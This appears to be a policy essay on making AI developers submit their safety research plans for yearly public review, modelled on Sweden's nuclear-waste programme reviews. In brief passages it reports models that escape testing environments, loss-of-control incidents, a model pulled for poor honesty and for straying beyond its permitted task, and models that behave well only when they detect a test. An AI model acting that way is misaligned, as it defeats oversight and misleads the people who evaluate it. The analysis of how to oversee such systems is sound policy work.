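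California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, decide on safeguards, use outside assessors and protect their unreleased models, and they must review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. They send that office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. None of these documents has to include a research plan, and no authority approves the framework or sets conditions on it.

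California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a developer fails to follow its own framework. A research promise written into that document might become enforceable, which gives companies a reason to put such promises elsewhere. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. The Roadmap belongs to Anthropic's voluntary policy, and the company says the separation keeps that policy focused.

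New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act does not require them to submit a programme of future research.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its three elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own procedures, but none of these elements requires the company to say what research it will do.

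The European, Californian and New York rules do not require a plan for future research that an authority reviews and may attach conditions to, and neither does the accord as reported. Illinois' SB 315 still needs to be checked on this point. Even Anthropic's proposals for stricter law concentrate on models. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that developers test for catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, publish the findings and answer to an agency with power to act on the results.

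## Whether a mandated programme review would work for AI developers

A law on the Swedish model would make each large AI developer submit its safety research plans for public review. None of the main AI laws requires this yet, though several American proposals come close. Sweden's three-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, and the reviewers would face competing companies rather than a single jointly owned one, but a different design could solve both problems. Finding enough independent reviewers would be harder, as would judging research when nobody agrees what result would be enough.

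### The nearest proposals

In October 2023 a group that included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, 2023). Three years later Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, took up a similar idea in his Frontier AI Safety Act, which would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the spending publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Becker argues that people do not always know why AI behaves as it does, and compared the risk to boarding a plane that might have a 10% chance of crashing.

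Becker also held a forum with AI experts on what safety research is under way and what gaps remain. A programme review would require every developer to answer these questions. Under a spending rule, a company could meet its percentage by improving the filters on its current products and do nothing about controlling stronger models.

California's government published recommendations on 18 November 2026. The state would set baseline standards, require independent checks from training to deployment and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The podcast host Wiblin adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report every quarter how they divide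 their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the report but did not mention the cap among the measures he named.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for the safety frameworks companies publish, and never lower those standards. The group's case rests on the weakness of California's existing law, SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law lets a developer promise almost nothing, and drop a promise by publishing an updated policy. A developer could do the same with a research plan that no authority could question.

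None of these proposals is known to draw on the Swedish programmes, though an academic paper may have made the comparison.

### The Swedish duty rewritten for AI

The thresholds that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 could determine which companies have to submit a programme. According to Quartz (2026), they cover companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, provided that yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or AI research and development costs exceed $1 billion. Each company would submit its own programme, covering models it uses only internally as well as those it sells.

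The programme would have four parts:

- an overview of the questions the company must answer before it can safely build and use the systems it expects to have
- a detailed plan for two years, with staff, computing power and dates for each project
- results since the last programme, including failed and abandoned projects
- other approaches, and the evidence that would make the company switch to one of them

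The overview would serve the same purpose as in Sweden, where SKB has to account for waste it does not yet know how to handle. A developer with no dated goal for alignment would have to explain why. Anthropic's Roadmap has had no such goal since October 2026.

The reviewer could evaluate the same four matters as SSM: planned research, reported results, alternatives and intended measures. It would also need to assess whether the research will be finished before the company needs the answer. Swedish reviewers could worry less about timing because spent fuel can wait in storage pools. An AI developer can get similar extra time only by holding back its next model.

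In the United States the reviewer might be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI systems for the federal government. CAISI operates through voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*), so it would need new legal powers. It would publish each programme and invite comments from universities, evaluators, rival developers and campaign groups.

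Some of these groups would need money to take part. Swedish municipalities can reclaim certain costs from the Nuclear Waste Fund, and Regeringen's bill *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2023) proposed covering more of them. Regeringen's earlier memorandum *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* also listed support for non-profit associations. Without similar help, almost no one but the companies would have paid staff to respond to a technical document.

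In Sweden the regulator advises and the government sets conditions. Letting the reviewer of AI developers set conditions itself, subject to appeal in court, would remove the step that caused the longest delay in Sweden's 2022 round. Each condition should specify which question the company must answer and by when, but leave the choice of experiment to the company. The regulator could then fine a company that ignored a condition.

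The reviewer would read the full programme, and the public would read a redacted version. The reviewer would publish its review, the comments and a table in which the company answers each point from the previous round. SKB's early replies were hard to trace because there was no such table.

Money has often been a stronger pressure in Sweden than programme reviews. In December 2023, the government set three light conditions on the 2022 programme and sharply raised the nuclear waste fees. The fee for Ringhals was to be almost 9 öre per kilowatt-hour, according to MKG's *The government approves a large increase in the nuclear waste fees*. The industry lobbied against the increase, and the government approved it for one year instead of three.

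AI developers have no comparable clean-up costs that a state could estimate and charge for in advance, but a law could charge them for the reviews. A 1% levy on research spending would raise $100 million a year from ten developers that each spent $1 billion a year. ArcaMax reports that one bill in Congress would authorise the same sum for CAISI in each of three years.

Becker's minimum share could be combined with the levy, and the programme would make compliance easier to check. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power, partly because the company never said what counted towards it. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work to avoid a cap on AI research, and they could also relabel work to meet a minimum for safety research. A list of projects showing the computing power each one uses would at least let a reviewer question the labels.

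### How often to review

SSM had six months to review the programme in the 2022 round, according to its *Sammanställning av inkomna remissynpunkter på SKB:s redovisning i Fud-program 2022*, and it met the deadline. The round took almost fifteen months because of the wait for the government's decision.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 13 times as long over the fifteen months before the government decided, and 512 times as long over a three-year cycle. If models could do an hour's work when a company submitted one programme, they could do about 13 working weeks' worth when it submitted the next.

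Even the latest Swedish round, which took under nine months, would span just over two doublings. The six-year plan that Swedish law requires would span eighteen, a factor of about 262,000, and no company could sensibly plan experiments for models that different.

The measure suggests how quickly a plan's assumptions about AI abilities will become outdated. It does not show that danger grows at the same rate, or that a safety result becomes outdated every four months. The tasks are mostly software work that researchers can score, and a model that succeeds 80% of the time still fails often. METR, which devised the measure, said in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is hardest to follow for the strongest models. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate, because even with a doubling time of seven months, closer to the average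 since 2019, the measure would grow by a factor of about 35 in three years.

Some research questions far outlast individual AI models. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test its methods on deliberately misaligned models, and by October 2026 Anthropic had done less of this than it intended. A reviewer who had asked for such tests in 2023 would have had good reason to ask for them again.

A full programme every year, with a decision within four months, seems a reasonable compromise. The reviewer could spend one month taking comments, two on the review and one settling the conditions. The decision would come about one doubling after submission, and the next programme two doublings after that. Each two-year plan would overlap with the next, as SKB's six-year plans do. A six-month cycle would follow the models more closely, but reviewers would spend four months of every six reviewing, and companies would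 have few new results to report.

Between programmes, a company should submit a short update when:

- its models pass the level of ability that the plan assumed
- the share of its computing power going to AI that does AI research passes a set level
- a test or incident contradicts something the plan relied on
- it drops or postpones a goal

California's proposed quarterly reports would provide the figures for the second trigger. OpenAI says its agents can already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and it wants governments to develop common ways of measuring such progress. Until they do, companies would largely decide for themselves whether they had reached a trigger, and they could also argue about the wording. In 2022 the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical"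 incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The fixed yearly date is therefore a necessary backstop.

Passing the law and bringing it into force could take as long as a Swedish review. Wiblin notes that a California law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, more than thirteen months after the state published its recommendations. Lawmakers could make it effective on signature with a two-thirds majority in both houses. If they passed it by a simple majority in a special session, it would take effect about three months after the session ended.

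### Competitors and their secrets

The four Swedish reactor owners have no reason to hide research on copper from one another. AI developers, however, compete for customers and staff, and a detailed programme could show rivals which ideas a company thinks are promising. A company that expects its competitors to read its programme will probably make it vague.

However, developers already let outsiders see more sensitive material. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see source code, training data, unfinished models and discussions among OpenAI's researchers. A public reviewer could read a research programme under similar confidentiality rules.

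Outside specialists would still see only the redacted version, and the cuts in SKB's 2025 programme showed that their comments quickly become less useful when detail is missing. A company should therefore have to justify each deletion to the reviewer and should not be able to remove a whole subject from the public text.

Separate programmes would also have an advantage over Sweden's single programme, because a reviewer who read them all could see if every company was neglecting the same question or several were repeating the same experiment. The reviewer could report this without revealing which company planned what.

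Companies could still share some of the work. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body might take on research that no single company wants to pay for, somewhat as SKB does. But its owners would have an interest in the outcome, as SKB's do, so it should have to submit a programme too.

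### Who would do the reviewing

Hatheway writes that most researchers who can evaluate the strongest AI systems work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70% of new PhDs in AI go straight into the private sector, and private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Wiblin says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. METR has reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and will carry out two assessments at OpenAI under the new agreements. If the same few organisations also had to review research programmes, they might do less auditing.

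Reading a programme takes fewer people than testing a model, though. SSM produced its 143-page review of the 2022 programme with a working group of 17 and a case officer. It reviewed the 2025 programme with twelve people in six months. Even if all twelve had worked on nothing else, the review would have taken six person-years. At that rate, reviewing six AI developers every year would take 36 full-time reviewers. AI plans may be harder to assess, but SSM's staff surely had other duties, so the estimate is probably not far too low.

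A $100 million budget would allow about $2.8 million for each of those 36 reviewers. CAISI would also need the money for other work, but pay looks like a smaller obstacle than finding people who know the field and hold no shares in the companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. Congress could extend that check to programme reviewers.

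Independent reviewers also need protection from governments. Kärnavfallsrådet, the Swedish Council for Nuclear Waste, had three months for its opinion on the 2022 programme instead of the usual nine, because the government was closing it down at the end of that year. A levy fixed in law would make it harder to cut a reviewer's funding, though parliament could still abolish the levy.

Understaffing could also make the law ineffective, though less visibly. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations because developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. If a programme reviewer missed its deadline, the previous year's conditions could stay in force. No product would have to wait for the review, so companies would have less reason to press for a hasty one, but they would also lose little if it never happened.

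### Research without an agreed goal

SKB had a repository to design and a legal limit on risk to meet. AI safety researchers have not agreed on what a safe system would look like or what limit on risk it should meet, so a reviewer could not tell whether a research programme would be sufficient even if it succeeded.

Progress can also reverse from one model to the next. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its permitted task, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Zvi quotes. SKB can measure how copper corrodes and rely on the result for decades because the metal does not change, but an AI developer has to show again that a method works on each new model.

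A reviewer can still judge the next step. OpenAI has described how it would make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training a new model. Zvi thought this would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out fully, but was not sure it would be enough. A programme could list the evidence the company will need for its next two safety cases and the research that should produce it. The reviewer could then identify any needed evidence that no project would produce.

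SSM reviews the repository for long-lived waste in much this way. It has no site or final design to assess, but it can identify missing data. SSM has an advantage, however, because SKB's calculations showed roughly how far the design was from the dose limit. Until an authority sets limits for AI, reviewers could criticise the gaps in a plan but could not say how close the company was to closing them. This is a strong reason to combine programme reviews with the government standards that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants.

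### Plans that repeat themselves or settle too early

SKB's account of the long-lived waste repository hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, and an AI developer with a yearly deadline would have even more reason to reuse old text. A well-written plan could also hide a lack of real work. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in autumn 2026, argues that specific rules and new laws are not enough without a change of culture. Zvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, saying that a determined company can game any rule.

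A plan with figures gives employees something to hold the company to, though a law cannot create a good safety culture. The sources who told *Fortune* about OpenAI's 20% pledge could describe a shortfall because the company had published a number. The law could also give safety staff the right to tell the reviewer, in confidence, when a listed project had not received its planned staff or computing power. If a company repeated text from one programme to the next, the reviewer could ask what happened to each goal in the previous programme. If a company ignored the same comment from the reviewer twice, the comment would become a binding condition.

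Public review could also commit everyone to one method too soon. Swedish reviewers supported KBS-3 so consistently that SKB never had to spend much on an alternative. In AI, a joint standards body might settle on the methods of its three largest members, and a reviewer might then count a company's use of other methods as a gap in its plan. The proposal that standards should never become weaker makes sense for levels of protection, but applied to research methods it could keep companies using an old technique after someone had found a better one.

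The reviewer could reduce this risk by requiring each company to fund at least two approaches that would not fail for the same reason, without choosing the approaches itself. For example, behavioural tests may fail if a model learns to behave well only when it detects a test, but research on what happens inside the model might still reveal the problem. It also helps that there are several AI developers, because they are less likely to all make a given mistake than a single company like SKB.

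### Research that is itself dangerous

Safety researchers train models to deceive, search for ways past filters against biological weapons and measure how well models can hack, and this work can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A reviewer who demanded more tests might cause more accidents, and attackers could learn from a published programme which safeguards a company doubted.

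Companies already run hazardous experiments, mostly without any outsider having seen the plan. Under a review, they would describe this work in a confidential section and explain how they would contain it. The reviewer could require stronger containment before the work began. Accepting a programme would not give permission for everything in it, just as SKB still needs separate licences and safety approvals for its facilities in Sweden.

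Research that makes AI both safer and more powerful is harder to deal with. OpenAI wants to build automated researchers that work under human supervision on alignment and on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. A cap on computing power for AI-run research would restrict the safety work too. If lawmakers exempted safety research, companies would have a reason to label as much of their work as possible as safety. The reviewer would have to decide whether each large project counts as safety research, and for some there may be no clear answer.

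### Beside audits, safety cases and incident reports

Each of the main oversight tools deals with a different question:

| Tool | Main question | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Does the company follow its rules and the required standards? | During development and use |
| Safety case | Does the evidence show that this model or training run is safe enough? | Before the company goes ahead |
| Incident report | What went wrong? | Within days |
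| Programme review | What does the company still need to find out, and could its research do so? | Yearly, with updates |

An audit can come close to a programme review. Transluce, for example, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to see what is missing or could be improved. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed to the subject. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow. A programme reviewer would decide for itself what to question, including subjects that have no tests to audit yet.

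Incident reports provide facts that a research plan needs. The FRONTIER Act would require them within 72 hours, and three of its four definitions of a critical incident do not require any harm. California's recommendations would cut the deadline for most reports from 15 days to two. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported under the European rules. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which he called one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Even complete reports on all 80 would not oblige the company to say what research it would do to prevent another, but a programme reviewer could go through them and ask.

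A programme might also help courts judge whether a developer had taken reasonable precautions. In September 2026 US senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof of such precautions, but Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). A company that had ignored a gap the reviewer identified would find it harder to call its precautions reasonable. However, a company might also use the reviewer's approval as a defence after an accident. The law should therefore state that approval of a programme does not certify any model as safe, just as SSM's review does not certify a repository.

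A programme review could not stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The judge could act only on a foreseeable and close danger serious enough to cost over $1 billion or to kill or badly injure over 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. A condition on research could apply much earlier, when a company knew too little about its next model for anyone to prove such a risk.
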